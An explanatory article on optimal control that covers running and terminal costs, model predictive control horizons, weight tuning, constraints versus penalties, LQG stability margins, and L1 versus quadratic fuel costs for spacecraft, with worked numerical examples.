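# Running costs and terminal costs: how an autonomous controller's objective is written, and why its behaviour can differ from what was intended

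## What are a running cost and a terminal cost?

Optimal control is the mathematics and engineering of steering a system over time so that a chosen number, the cost, is as small as possible. The system may be a rocket, a chemical plant, a car or a national economy. Much of the theory dates from the 1950s, when Lev Pontryagin in the Soviet Union and Richard Bellman in the United States developed two ways of finding the best course of action.

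The designer states the goal as a cost, which usually has two parts. A running cost builds up while the system operates, based on quantities such as fuel used, elapsed time, or distance from the middle of the lane. A terminal cost is added once, based on the system's final state, such as how far it is from the goal and how fast it is still moving. The controller, in practice a computer program, looks for the course of action with the lowest total cost. It has no other information about what the designer wants, so if the total leaves something out or weights it wrongly, the controller can achieve a very low total while serving the designer's purpose badly.

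### One vehicle and its cost

Suppose a vehicle is standing on a straight road and should stop at a goal 10 metres ahead. Its state x is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment, here its position p and speed v. The control u is what the controller chooses, here the acceleration. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and control into the next state. In a rough version with one-second steps, the new position is the old position plus the old speed, and the new speed is the old speed plus the acceleration. The horizon is the time over which the controller adds up cost, here four steps.

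In continuous time the cost has the form

J = φ(x(T)) + ∫ L(x(t), u(t), t) dt,

where the integral runs from time 0 to the end of the horizon, T. The running cost L is a rate of charge, so much per second for being in this state and using this control at this time. The terminal cost φ depends only on where the system is at T. With N separate steps the integral becomes a sum:

J = φ(x(N)) + L(x(0), u(0)) + L(x(1), u(1)) + … + L(x(N−1), u(N−1)).

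Liberzon (2011), in a textbook on optimal control, gives the traditional names for three forms of the problem. A problem with both a running cost and a terminal cost is in Bolza form, one with only a running cost is in Lagrange form, and one with only a terminal cost is in Mayer form.

For the vehicle, let the running cost be u², a crude charge for effort, and let the terminal cost be (p − 10)² + v², which charges for missing the goal and for still moving. (The weights on these terms are all 1 here; choosing them is a subject of its own.) One possible plan is to accelerate by 3, then 1, then −1, then −3:

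| Time | Position | Speed | Acceleration chosen | Effort charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | −3 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | none | 20 |

The vehicle stops exactly at the goal, so the terminal cost is zero and the total is 20. A gentler plan of 2, 1, −1, −2 stops it at 7 metres, three metres short of the goal. The effort is then 10 and the terminal cost is 9, so the total is 19, slightly lower than for the plan that reaches the goal.

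A goal does not have to appear in the cost. In Liberzon's introductory example, a car must come to rest at a fixed point in the least possible time. The running cost is the constant 1, so its integral is the elapsed time, and there is no terminal cost. Arrival and the limit on acceleration are constraints, which are requirements the solution must meet regardless of their effect on the cost.

### Turning one kind of cost into the other

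The difference between running and terminal cost looks fundamental, but mathematically it is a matter of bookkeeping. To turn a running cost into a terminal one, add a state variable z that records the total so far. It starts at zero, and at each step it grows by that step's running cost:

z(0) = 0, and z(k+1) = z(k) + L(x(k), u(k)).

At the end of the horizon, z(N) equals the total running cost. The designer can therefore drop the running cost and use φ(x(N)) + z(N) as the terminal cost without changing any plan's total. The last column of the table shows z. The plan that reaches the goal ends with z = 20 and φ = 0, so its total is still 20. In continuous time, z grows at the rate L, and the same argument applies.

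A terminal cost can also be converted into a running cost, because its value at the end equals its value at the start plus all its changes in between. Along the plan in the table, (p − 10)² + v² takes the values 100, 109, 65, 18 and 0, so the changes are +9, −44, −47 and −18, which sum to −100. Adding each change to the running cost as it happens ranks plans the same way as adding φ at the end, because every plan has the same starting value of 100. Three of the four changes are negative, so in effect they reward progress. In continuous time, Liberzon shows that the amount to add to L is the rate at which φ changes along the trajectory, which requires φ to have derivatives. Cliff, in the lecture slides *Mayer Cost Functional*, gets the same result with an extra state and an extra control. The extra control is the rate added to the running cost. It can take any value at any moment, but an end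 condition requires the amounts added over time to total φ.

The two forms are interchangeable only for a controller that optimises over the whole horizon, and many controllers in use do not.

### Plans, feedback and short horizons

The simplest way to use a plan is open-loop control, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes as feeding a fixed sequence of actions into the system whatever state it is in. This works if the model of the dynamics is exactly right. If the wheels slip in the first second and the vehicle gains 2 metres per second instead of the planned 3, the remaining commands still go out unchanged, and the vehicle ends at 7 metres, rolling backwards at 1 metre per second.

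Feedback, or closed-loop control, replaces the list of commands with a rule that assigns a control to each measured state. After the slip the measured speed is 2, and the rule supplies the acceleration for that speed without needing any information about the slip. Pontryagin's maximum principle characterises the best control along one trajectory, so it leads to an open-loop answer. Bellman's dynamic programming gives a feedback rule, but the calculation is usually much harder.

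What makes Bellman's method work is the cost-to-go, the least further cost that any continuation can achieve from a given state. The calculation runs backwards. At the end of the horizon the cost-to-go is just the terminal cost. One step earlier, the method tries each control in each state, adds the running cost of the step to the cost-to-go of the state it leads to, and keeps the smallest sum:

V(k, x) = min over u of [ L(x, u) + V(k+1, next state) ], with V(N, x) = φ(x).

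If the vehicle is at 7 metres and moving at 3 at time 3, its next position is 10 whatever control it applies, so the remaining cost is u² + (3 + u)². This is least at u = −1.5, where it equals 4.5. Braking to a full stop would give a cost of 9. With ten possible controls and twenty steps, brute force has to compare 10²⁰ trajectories from a single starting point, while the backward method, on a system with a thousand states, needs about 200,000 additions and covers every starting point.

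Even so, the number of states is often far too large. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) note in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* that on a motorway it grows exponentially with the number of surrounding vehicles. Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way around this. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. The controller measures the state, uses an internal model to plan over a short horizon, applies only the first control of that plan, then measures and plans again. Each plan is usually open-loop, but constantly replanning from new measurements makes the overall process a form of feedback. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises MPC as optimisation over a rolling, truncated horizon with an approximate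 terminal cost.

"Terminal cost" has shifted its meaning slightly here. In the original problem it is a charge at the end of the task. In MPC it is a charge at the end of each planning window, and it stands in for everything that happens afterwards. Ideally it would equal the cost-to-go. Hamze and colleagues point out that, constraints beyond the window aside, a planner with the exact cost-to-go as its terminal cost would act optimally even with a horizon of one step. (Designers rarely have it, and the conditions that a substitute must meet come later.)

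The split between running and terminal cost matters in design because it can change what the vehicle does when its planning horizon is shorter than the task. Suppose the vehicle has a two-step horizon and φ applies only at the true end of the task. For the first two seconds, the planning window includes only the running cost of effort, so the vehicle stands still. It sets off only when the end is within two steps, and it finishes 6 metres short, moving at 2 metres per second, with a total cost of 60. If changes in φ are instead counted as they happen, which is equivalent to applying φ at the end of every window, the vehicle sets off at once with the same two-step horizon. It finishes 0.4 metres past the goal, moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a total cost of 21.6. Over the full four steps, the two versions rank every plan identically.

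The truck study of Hamze and colleagues found a more dangerous case of the same failure to account for the future. Their planner chose accelerations and lane changes in simulated traffic. With a horizon of one step and no terminal cost, it collided in 86 of 100 episodes. The running cost favoured holding the reference speed behind a slow vehicle, and by the time the shrinking gap affected the cost, braking already carried a high cost. Adding a terminal cost, learned beforehand, that heavily penalised being close to a slow vehicle reduced collisions to zero at the same horizon. Adding a second step, which extended the horizon by 0.4 seconds, did the same without a terminal cost. A terminal cost was therefore not the only remedy, but a planner with a one-step horizon needed something to represent what would happen after that step.

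### From cost to reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions, uses the same quantities under other names. Reward is negative cost, and value is negative cost-to-go, according to Vernade and colleagues.

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Control | Action |
| Controller, feedback rule | Policy |
| Running cost | Reward at each step, sign reversed |
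| Terminal cost | Reward at the end of the episode, sign reversed |
| Cost-to-go | Value, sign reversed |
| Minimise total cost | Maximise total reward |

Control theorists also use "value function" for the cost-to-go, which is minimised, whereas the value function in reinforcement learning is maximised. Reinforcement learning also tends to discount later rewards, multiplying the reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, so a discount, like a short horizon, reduces the influence of later events.

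Hamze and colleagues relied on the translation. They trained a learning agent with the negative of the planner's running cost as its reward, then reversed the sign of the values it had learned and used the result as the planner's terminal cost. A mistake in the running cost would have carried over into the reward, so what is true of a badly written cost is generally true of a badly written reward.

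### What the designer wants, what the designer writes, what the system does

The designer's intended objective is for the small vehicle to stop at the goal. The written cost is u² at each step plus (p − 10)² + v² at the end. The behaviour is what the vehicle then does. When the controller plans over the whole four-step horizon, the plan with the lowest total, 12.8, leaves the vehicle 1.3 metres short of the goal and still moving at 1.5 metres per second. Among plans that stop at the goal, the one in the table has the lowest total, 20. The controller has minimised the written cost correctly, but that cost does not quite match the designer's objective.

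Researchers at DeepMind draw the same distinction in other words. Analytics India Magazine reports that they separate the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour"). Control engineers such as Reiter and colleagues make a related distinction within the written cost, between tracking costs, which penalise departure from a reference path, and "economic" costs, which measure the quantity of interest itself, such as time, energy or money. A tracking cost is often a stand-in from the start, since few people care about the reference path for its own sake.

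Bad behaviour does not by itself show that the cost is wrong. When a vehicle halts three metres from its goal, there are at least four possible causes:

- The cost is wrong, and halting there really does give the lowest total.
- The model of the system is wrong, for instance because the real brakes are stronger than the modelled ones.
- The optimisation is incomplete, because the program ran out of time before it found the best plan.
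- The sensing is faulty, and the position reading is three metres out.

Hamze and colleagues likewise treat noise in the truck's measurements and error in its predictions of other drivers as separate sources of uncertainty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, separates the world model, which describes how a system affects its surroundings, from the specification of which effects are acceptable. A short horizon with a poor terminal cost is harder to classify, but it counts here as a wrong cost because the designer uses the terminal cost to account for what happens after the horizon.

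The discussion below is about wrong costs, and covers other causes only where they might be mistaken for a wrong cost. An engineer can often tell them apart by comparing the written cost of what the system did with the written cost of what the designer wanted it to do. If the wanted behaviour has the lower cost, the fault lies in the model, the optimisation or the sensing. For the small vehicle, rolling on has a cost of 12.8 and stopping at the goal has a cost of 20, so a better sensor or a faster computer would not make it stop.

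## How do the terms and their weights decide what the controller does?

The small vehicle stops short of its goal because all the weights in its cost are 1, and beyond a certain point, getting closer would add more effort cost than it would take off the terminal cost. This tradeoff is easier to see in a simpler system whose best plan has a formula.

### A cart that stops halfway

A cart stands at x = 0 on a straight track, and the controller sets its speed directly. In symbols, x′ = u, where x′ is the rate at which the position changes. The goal is d metres away, the cart has T seconds, and the cost is

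J = ∫ u² dt + s(x(T) − d)².

The running cost is again a crude penalty on effort (whether u² measures fuel is a separate question). The weight s sets the penalty for missing the goal.

Suppose for the moment that the cart must end at some position X. Its average speed is then X/T, and any plan amounts to that average plus variations that cancel out over the journey. The variations add their own squares to the effort and nothing to the distance, so the cheapest plan keeps the speed constant, and its effort is X²/T. That leaves only X to choose:

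J = X²/T + s(X − d)².

Going further adds effort at the rate 2X/T per metre and reduces the terminal cost at the rate 2s(d − X). The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

X = sdT/(1 + sT), at a constant speed of sd/(1 + sT).

With 10 seconds and a goal at 100 metres, three values of s give these plans:

| Weight s | Speed (m/s) | Final position (m) | Effort | Terminal cost | Total |
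|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 826 | 83 | 909 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.0 | 980 | 10 | 990 |

At s = 0.1 the optimal plan is to stop halfway. Driving all the way would cost 1,000 in effort and standing still would cost 1,000 in terminal cost, while stopping at 50 metres costs 500 in total. This plan has the lowest total in the table, although it serves the designer worst. Totals under different weights are not comparable, so the designer cannot use them to detect the problem.

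No finite s brings the cart all the way to the goal. The penalty for missing grows with the square of the remaining distance, so it flattens out near the goal. Covering the last few centimetres barely reduces the penalty but still takes effort at a rate of about 20 per metre.

The fraction of the distance covered depends only on the product sT. Given 100 seconds instead of 10, the cart with s = 0.1 would reach 90.9 metres, so a weight tuned on one horizon can produce quite different behaviour on another. Small errors in the weight matter less, since raising s from 1 to 1.1 moves the stopping point by 0.8 metres.

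### How hard a regulator corrects

Many controllers have no destination. A regulator keeps a system near a set value, as cruise control does with a car's speed, and its cost usually has only running terms. The standard version is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. In the smallest case x is the deviation from the set value, the dynamics are again x′ = u, and the cost is

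J = ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt

over an unlimited horizon. The best controller is a feedback rule, u = −kx, and the number k is its gain. Under this rule a deviation that starts at x₀ shrinks exponentially, as e to the power −kt, and the cost works out at

J = (x₀²/2)(q/k + rk).

A low gain k makes q/k large because the deviation lasts longer, and a high gain makes rk large because the corrections are strong. Their sum is smallest at k = √(q/r).

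The controller depends only on the ratio of the weights, q/r. With q = r = 1, the gain is 1 and a deviation falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in one second. With q = r = 50, the total cost is fifty times as high but the controller is identical. The gain is the square root of the ratio, so making the response twice as fast requires quadrupling the ratio.

In larger systems the link between weight and behaviour is less direct. Recht (2018), in *The Linear Quadratic Regulator*, writes a cost for moving a quadrotor, a small four-propeller aircraft, to a target point. Position error has a weight of 1, speed has a weight of 0, and propeller force, which can drain the batteries, has a weight r₀ that the designer chooses. In a continuous-time model of such a vehicle, the response time varies with the fourth root of r₀, so halving it means dividing r₀ by 16, a figure few people would guess.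 In practice engineers pick weights, simulate, look at the response and adjust, so a weight often reflects which behaviour they liked in simulation, and only indirectly how much each quantity matters.

### Units and Bryson's rule

Weights have units, although designers often write them without any. Suppose a programmer changes the cart's position reading from metres to kilometres, but leaves the speed in metres per second and s at 1. A miss of 100 metres is now 0.1 kilometres, and its square is 0.01 instead of 10,000. This is equivalent to keeping the position in metres and reducing s to one millionth, so the optimal plan is to move the cart by one millimetre. Multiplying s by a million would restore the original behaviour. Similarly, changing an angle from degrees to radians divides its squared error by about 3,300.

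Bryson's rule, named after the American control theorist Arthur Bryson, gives starting weights that make each term independent of units. For each quantity, the designer chooses the largest acceptable value and sets the weight to one over its square, so the term equals 1 when the quantity is at its limit. If the regulator above may be off by 0.5 metres and may correct at 2 metres per second, then q = 1/0.5² = 4 and r = 1/2² = 0.25, so the gain is √16 = 4. A deviation of 0.5 metres then produces a correction of 2 metres per second. A deviation of 1 metre produces 4 metres per second, twice the acceptable value, because the weights only set the trade-off between deviation and correction speed and do not enforce either limit.

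For the cart, the running term builds up over ten seconds, so the designer also divides its weight by ten. An acceptable miss of 1 metre gives a terminal weight of 1, and an acceptable speed of 10 metres per second gives a running weight of 1/(10 × 10²) = 0.001. This is equivalent to s = 1,000, and the cart stops one centimetre short. Since s = 9.9 would have been enough to keep the miss to 1 metre, the rule is best treated as a first guess.

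### What a constraint does differently

A designer who wants the cart to arrive can replace the terminal cost with the constraint x(T) = d. The speed is then 10 metres per second and the effort is d²/T = 1,000. The weighted plans approach this one as s grows.

The constraint also implies a trade-off between effort and distance, though no weight for it is written down. If the goal were one metre closer, the effort would be 99²/10 = 980.1, so the last metre adds 19.9. The exact rate at the goal is 2d/T = 20 per metre. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which economists call a shadow price. *Counterfactual Programming for Optimal Control* (Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2020) uses multipliers to measure how hard each requirement is to satisfy, because a multiplier gives the change in the best achievable cost when a requirement is slightly tightened or loosened. In the weighted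 versions of the cart problem, the rate per metre at the stopping point is 10 for s = 0.1, 18.2 for s = 1 and 19.8 for s = 10, and it tends to 20 as s increases.

Pontryagin's method assigns a similar rate to the state at every moment. Mazouchi's notes on optimal control define it as the marginal change in the optimal cost per unit change in a state variable. For the constrained cart, the size of this rate stays at 20 for the whole journey, so a slight push forwards at any point would save effort at that rate.

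A weight sets how heavily the controller is penalised for missing the goal, but the size of the miss can still vary. A constraint requires the controller to reach the goal, whatever the running cost. If the goal moves to 1,000 metres, the cart with s = 10 stops 9.9 metres short instead of 1 metre short. The constrained cart still arrives, but the last metre now adds 200 to the running cost. Because arrival is required, the controller does not weigh that increase against the benefit of getting closer.

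### When the requirements cannot all be met

Suppose the cart's top speed is 8 metres per second. It can cover at most 80 metres in ten seconds, so no plan can meet the requirement to be at 100 metres. A solver reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no plan, although a cart that is already moving still needs one. Chamon and colleagues attribute such conflicts to designers who specify too much and to operating conditions that change.

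The usual remedy is a slack variable, an allowance e for falling short. The requirement becomes x(T) ≥ d − e, with e at least zero, and the cost gains a charge on e. The shape of this charge matters. A quadratic charge, s times e², brings back the earlier cart, which stops short even when it could arrive. A proportional charge, w times e, does not flatten out near the goal. Without the speed limit the best final position is then wT/2, up to a maximum of d:

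- At w = 15 the cart stops at 75 metres.
- At w = 25, above the shadow price of 20, it goes all the way to 100.
- At w = 25 with the speed limit restored, it goes to 80 metres, as far as it can.

Mathematicians call a penalty proportional to the violation an exact penalty, because above a certain finite weight the softened problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. That threshold is the shadow price, which changes with the situation. With the goal at 200 metres and no speed limit, the shadow price is 40, so w = 25 is too low and leaves the cart at 125 metres. When several requirements have slack variables, their relative weights decide which one is violated first.

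If a safety requirement is written as a cost term rather than a constraint, other terms can outweigh it. Suppose a delivery robot's cost is 1 per second of travel plus 100 for entering a cycle lane. When the detour around the lane adds 40 seconds, the robot stays out of the lane. When roadworks increase the added time to 150 seconds, the robot cuts through it. The designer may never have decided that saving 150 seconds justifies entering the lane, but the weight of 100 implies that it does. A constraint would keep the robot out however long the detour took.

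Constraints apply only to the predicted motion, so the robot can still enter the lane if the model is wrong or a sensor reading is bad. A controller that minimises time or effort also tends to plan motion right at the boundary. If it must stay at least a metre from a wall, it may plan to pass at exactly one metre, and any disturbance towards the wall then violates the constraint. Designers therefore add a margin or use a chance constraint, which requires the condition to hold with at least a stated probability.

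Limits on the controls can usually stay hard because the controller chooses those values, but a gust or a skid can push the state past its limits before the controller acts. A slack variable with an exact penalty works well when some violation of a state limit is tolerable. When none is, the designer needs a hard constraint and a fallback, such as braking to a halt, in case the solver finds no plan.

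### Fixed weights on changing ground

Even a well-chosen weight suits only particular conditions. Chamon and colleagues show this with a simulated vehicle that has to reach a point on unknown terrain. The friction coefficient is one over the squared distance to the goal, so it rises from 1 at a distance of 1 unit to about 11 just outside 0.3 units. Within 0.3 units there is no friction. The controller uses MPC to plan three half-second steps ahead, and it measures friction only where the vehicle is.

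With all weights fixed at 1, the vehicle slowed to small steps as the friction rose, and it took 53 steps, about 26 seconds, to come close to rest at the goal. At those weights, the extra effort of moving faster outweighed the benefit of arriving sooner. Chamon and colleagues point out that some applications would want this behaviour, so the slow approach is a fault only if the designer cares about arriving promptly.

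Their alternative starts by requiring zero error and zero control effort at every step, which is impossible. The algorithm then relaxes each requirement, with a penalty that rises with the amount of relaxation, until the marginal penalty equals the requirement's multiplier. For the cart, if relaxing the arrival requirement by e metres adds a penalty of e², the marginal penalty is 2e and the marginal saving in effort is 2(100 − e)/10. These are equal at e ≈ 9.1, which gives the same plan as s = 1.

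On the simulated terrain, this method brought the vehicle to the goal in 19 steps with a control energy (the sum of the squared controls) of 1.5. When Chamon and colleagues instead used a fixed weight on the state and raised it to 3.3, the vehicle also took 19 steps, but its control energy was 1.81, about a fifth more. So in this one simulation, adjusting the trade-off along the way saved energy but no steps compared with that fixed weight. It also avoided the search for a good fixed weight, which depends on the terrain. The designer still had to decide how heavily to penalise relaxing a requirement.

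All the plans so far, including the one that leaves the cart halfway, are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan does better on one term without doing worse on another. Chamon and colleagues note that Pareto optimal solutions can still vary widely in how well they work in practice. Pareto optimality also covers only the quantities that have a term in the cost.

### A property the cost leaves out

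The December 1971 issue of the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* contained both a case for quadratic costs and an attack on them. In the attack, *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) argued that control by a quadratic cost is usually not feasible for industrial plants that run near a steady state and, where it is feasible, "can have serious defects". In a later history of the subject, *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, Safonov and Fan (1997) quote Rosenbrock and McMorran's complaint about one such defect: the theory ignored the essential requirement for an adequate stability margin when the gains of the feedback loops change, in any combination.

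If a valve opens only 70 per cent as far as the controller commands, the loop's gain is 0.7 times the planned value. A quadratic cost on deviation and effort has no term for the stability margin, which is how much change of this kind the loop can undergo before deviations grow instead of dying away.

Michael Athans at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the case in favour. His tutorial, *The role and use of the stochastic linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem in control system design* (1971), set out a complete design procedure and was not a reply to Rosenbrock and McMorran. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller he described combines the regulator with a Kalman filter, a program that estimates the state from noisy and incomplete measurements. The designer works out an ideal trajectory, the filter estimates how far the system has strayed from it, and the regulator corrects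 the difference.

*The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* (Athans, 1972) followed a year later as a version for economists. Athans claimed that computers would readily generate the details of a design once someone had stated the problem, so success depended on the designer's ability to translate physical requirements into mathematics. The two sides were closer than a reader would expect from the titles. Athans wrote that a universal method must take into account, among other things, sensitivity to changes in the plant, and he observed that most successes had come in aerospace, where the dynamics are far better understood than in chemical plants. Safonov and Fan also quote him as writing in 1971 that the most pressing need concerned "modeling inaccuracy".

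The plain regulator has good stability margins even though its cost does not mention them. Suppose the system drifts away from its set value when left alone, so that x′ = ax + u with a above zero. The optimal gain k is then a + √(a² + q/r), which is more than 2a whatever the weights. If the actuator delivers m times the commanded control, the deviation still dies away as long as mk is greater than a, which is true for every m of one half or more. Athans's student P. K. Wong proved the general result in 1975. According to Safonov and Fan, the regulator tolerates a 50 per cent loss of gain, or any increase, in every control channel at once. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* adds a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees, which is a tolerance for delay, provided that the weights are positive and the cost has no terms mixing state and control.

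These guarantees assume that the controller can measure the whole state. LQG controllers are designed for the more common case in which it can't, and their early trials went badly. Safonov and Fan describe a classified study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They also cite a design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft that ended by recommending common-sense changes to the theoretical design. They blame neglected stability margins in both cases. That diagnosis is plausible but hard to check because the submarine study was classified, and Safonov helped develop the theory that addressed this neglect.

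A mathematical counterexample settled the question of guarantees. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, consists of three words: "There are none." His example has two state variables, one actuator and one noisy measurement. Let q be the weight on the state error and give the assumed disturbance the same strength, with the control weight and the measurement noise both at 1. The loop becomes unstable once the actuator's gain rises above its planned value by more than the fraction

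1/(2 + √(4 + q))².

At q = 1 that is 5.6 per cent, at q = 100 it is 0.7 per cent, and at q = 10,000 it is about 0.01 per cent, far less than the error in any real actuator. Each of these controllers is exactly optimal for its cost. A higher q specifies tighter control, and engineers had often raised both numbers because they believed this made a design less sensitive to errors.

The LQG controller can lack a wide stability margin because its cost accounts for random disturbances and measurement noise of a stated strength but treats the actuator's gain as known exactly. A wide margin does not itself lower this cost, so the optimiser will reduce it for any improvement in the total, however small. The regulator's wide margins come from the structure of its solution, and adding a filter changes that structure. The designer therefore cannot infer from a controller's optimality whether it has a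 property that the cost leaves out.

Defenders of LQG accept the result but dispute its importance. Ursu and Toader argue that one shortcoming cannot discredit such a flexible method, and Doyle himself suggested that a deliberately less optimal filter might restore some margin. It is less clear how easily a designer can do this by adjusting weights. The web note *You are not fair with LQG!* concerns a textbook example in which an LQG controller performed badly. Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University designed an alternative that responded well, and the textbook's side conceded that a good engineer can probably make any method work on a system with one input and one output. In 2005 they withdrew part of the concession. The simulation that had persuaded them tested only the response to commands, which Lindberg's design did improve. The feedback part of his design was identical to the original,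 so it resisted disturbances just as poorly and was no more robust.

Control theorists then wrote the missing property into the problem itself. In robust control, which grew out of this work, the designer states a range for each uncertain gain, and the controller must remain stable across the whole range. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, gives the general rule that whatever the designer cares about has to appear in the cost, the constraints or the solution method. He adds that robust control is difficult and seldom taught, and that real systems get much of their robustness from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

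## Does the "fuel" term measure fuel?

A cost can also include something the designer cares about but measure it badly. Propellant is the usual example. Ross's *Space Trajectory Optimization and L1-Optimal Control Problems* starts from the fact that a space mission's feasibility depends largely on how much propellant it needs. Yet *Sum-of-Norms Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Maneuvering*, by Leomanni, Bianchini and colleagues, reports that the aerospace control literature still mostly uses a quadratic cost, ∫u² dt, which penalises the square of the thrust.

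A rocket whose exhaust leaves at constant speed burns propellant at a rate proportional to its thrust, u, so the total burned is proportional to ∫|u| dt, called an L1 cost. The integral uses the absolute value because braking burns as much as accelerating. A thruster that fires at 1 newton for 10 seconds burns the same amount as one that fires at 2 newtons for 5 seconds, and gives the same total push. The squared cost, ∫u² dt, is 10 for the first and 20 for the second. A controller that minimises the squared cost therefore favours long, weak burns, even where short, strong ones would use less propellant.

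### Why designers use the square

The function |u| has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, and many fast optimisation methods need a slope that changes smoothly. *Fast Solution of Optimal Control Problems with L1 Cost* (Le Cleac'h and Manchester) attributes the difficulty of L1 problems to this corner. The squared cost in the linear-quadratic regulator has no corner, and the regulator can be solved with a formula. Bakolas (2019) draws the same contrast and adds that L1 solutions are generally sparse, meaning the thrust is zero much of the time.

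A second difficulty is that charging for |u| can make the best plan switch abruptly between full thrust and none. At each moment, Pontryagin's method gives the benefit p of one more unit of thrust. If the charge is |u|, each extra unit adds 1 to the cost however hard the engine is already firing, so the best choice is full thrust when p is above 1 and no thrust when it is below. Tafazzol, Taheri and Li (2024) point out in *Comparison of Control Regularization Techniques for Minimum-Fuel Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* that the number and timing of the switches are unknown in advance, and that the jumps can make a derivative-based solver fail. If the charge is u², each extra unit adds more than the last, and the best thrust is p/2, which varies smoothly.

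### Moving a mass from rest to rest

Suppose a spacecraft must move a distance d in time T, starting and ending at rest, with no force acting on it except its own thrust. If u is its acceleration and we ignore the small loss of mass as it burns propellant, the fuel used is proportional to ∫|u| dt, the total change in speed, which engineers call delta-v. In the numerical examples, d is 600 metres and T is 600 seconds, so the average speed d/T is 1 metre per second.

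The plan has to meet two conditions. The changes in speed must cancel, so ∫u dt = 0. A push at time t also affects the position for the remaining T − t seconds, so ∫(T − t)u dt = d. Under these conditions, the u that minimises ∫u² dt is a straight line in time. To end at rest, the line must cross zero at the midpoint, so u = a(1 − 2t/T). The second condition then becomes aT²/6 = d, which gives a = 6d/T² and

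u = (6d/T²)(1 − 2t/T).

The speed rises to 3d/(2T) at the midpoint, then falls back to zero. Gaining and losing that speed takes 3d/T of fuel, or 3 metres per second in the example.

The craft must average a speed of d/T, so its top speed must be at least d/T. Gaining and then losing that speed takes at least 2d/T of fuel. To use only that much, the craft must travel at constant speed the whole way, with an instantaneous push at each end. The quadratic plan burns 50 per cent more than this minimum.

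Real engines cannot deliver instantaneous pushes, so a fairer comparison limits both plans to the same acceleration. Let the limit be 6d/T², the peak of the quadratic plan. The fuel-saving plan burns at the limit for a time τ, coasts, and brakes for τ. Its top speed is 6dτ/T², and it covers that speed times T − τ. Setting this distance equal to d gives

τ(T − τ) = T²/6, so τ ≈ 0.211T.

The fuel is twice the top speed, about 2.54d/T, so the quadratic plan burns about 18 per cent more. The gap depends on how strong the engine is:

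| Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Length of each burn (s) | Least fuel (m/s) | Excess of the quadratic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 300 | 4.00 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 127 | 2.54 | 18% |
| 0.02 | 55 | 2.20 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.03 | 47% |
| none | 0 | 2.00 | 50% |

In the first row the engine is only just strong enough, so only one plan is feasible, and it is optimal under both costs. A stronger engine allows shorter burns, but the quadratic controller does not use the extra thrust.

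### How the thruster layout changes the answer

A spacecraft can thrust along three axes, and its engine layout determines how the three components of thrust add up to fuel use. Leomanni and colleagues give the rule for two layouts, citing an earlier paper by Ross. If a single engine swivels in any direction, fuel use depends on the length of the thrust vector, its 2-norm. If the craft has fixed thrusters along each axis, each burns separately, and fuel use depends on the sum of the absolute components, the 1-norm. A thrust of 3 units forwards and 4 sideways takes 5 units of fuel with the swivelling engine and 7 with the fixed thrusters. The squared cost is 25 for both layouts, so it doesn't reflect this difference in fuel use.

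Even the appropriate norm may approximate propellant use rather than measure it. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) describes a planner that left out the craft's orientation, although actual propellant use depends on which body-mounted thrusters fire. The planner minimised the 2-norm, in effect the best-case propellant use, and a later step allocated the thrust. The paper reports that the 2-norm was a good proxy in numerical experiments.

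### What simulated rendezvous show

Leomanni and colleagues compared the costs on a simulated rendezvous in a circular orbit. The spacecraft started 110 kilometres from its target along the orbit and 1.4 kilometres to the side. MPC planned three orbits ahead, and the simulation ran for about seven. One controller charged for the norm that matched the thruster layout, and the other used a standard quadratic cost. Fuel is in units of one time step at full thrust:

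| Thruster layout | Norm-based cost | Quadratic cost | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swivelling engine | 87.2 | 93.1 | 7% |
| Fixed thrusters on each axis | 105.3 | 114 | 8% |

The norm-based controllers also reached the target sooner, while the quadratic one oscillated slowly around it. However, all the controllers used the same weights on deviation from the target, and a weight has a different effect when the terms are squared, so some of the difference could be due to tuning.

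Hartley, Gallieri and Maciejowski (2013), in *Terminal Spacecraft Rendezvous and Capture with LASSO Model Predictive Control*, dealt with this by tuning each cost separately for low propellant use and accurate capture. They simulated the last 200 metres of an approach in Mars orbit, with sensor noise. Their main alternative, LASSO, keeps the quadratic cost and adds a penalty on the absolute value of thrust. When the thrusters could deliver arbitrarily small forces, the quadratic controller used a delta-v of 0.86 to 0.91 metres per second, depending on the accuracy required, which was 20 to 24 per cent more than the 0.70 to 0.75 used by LASSO.

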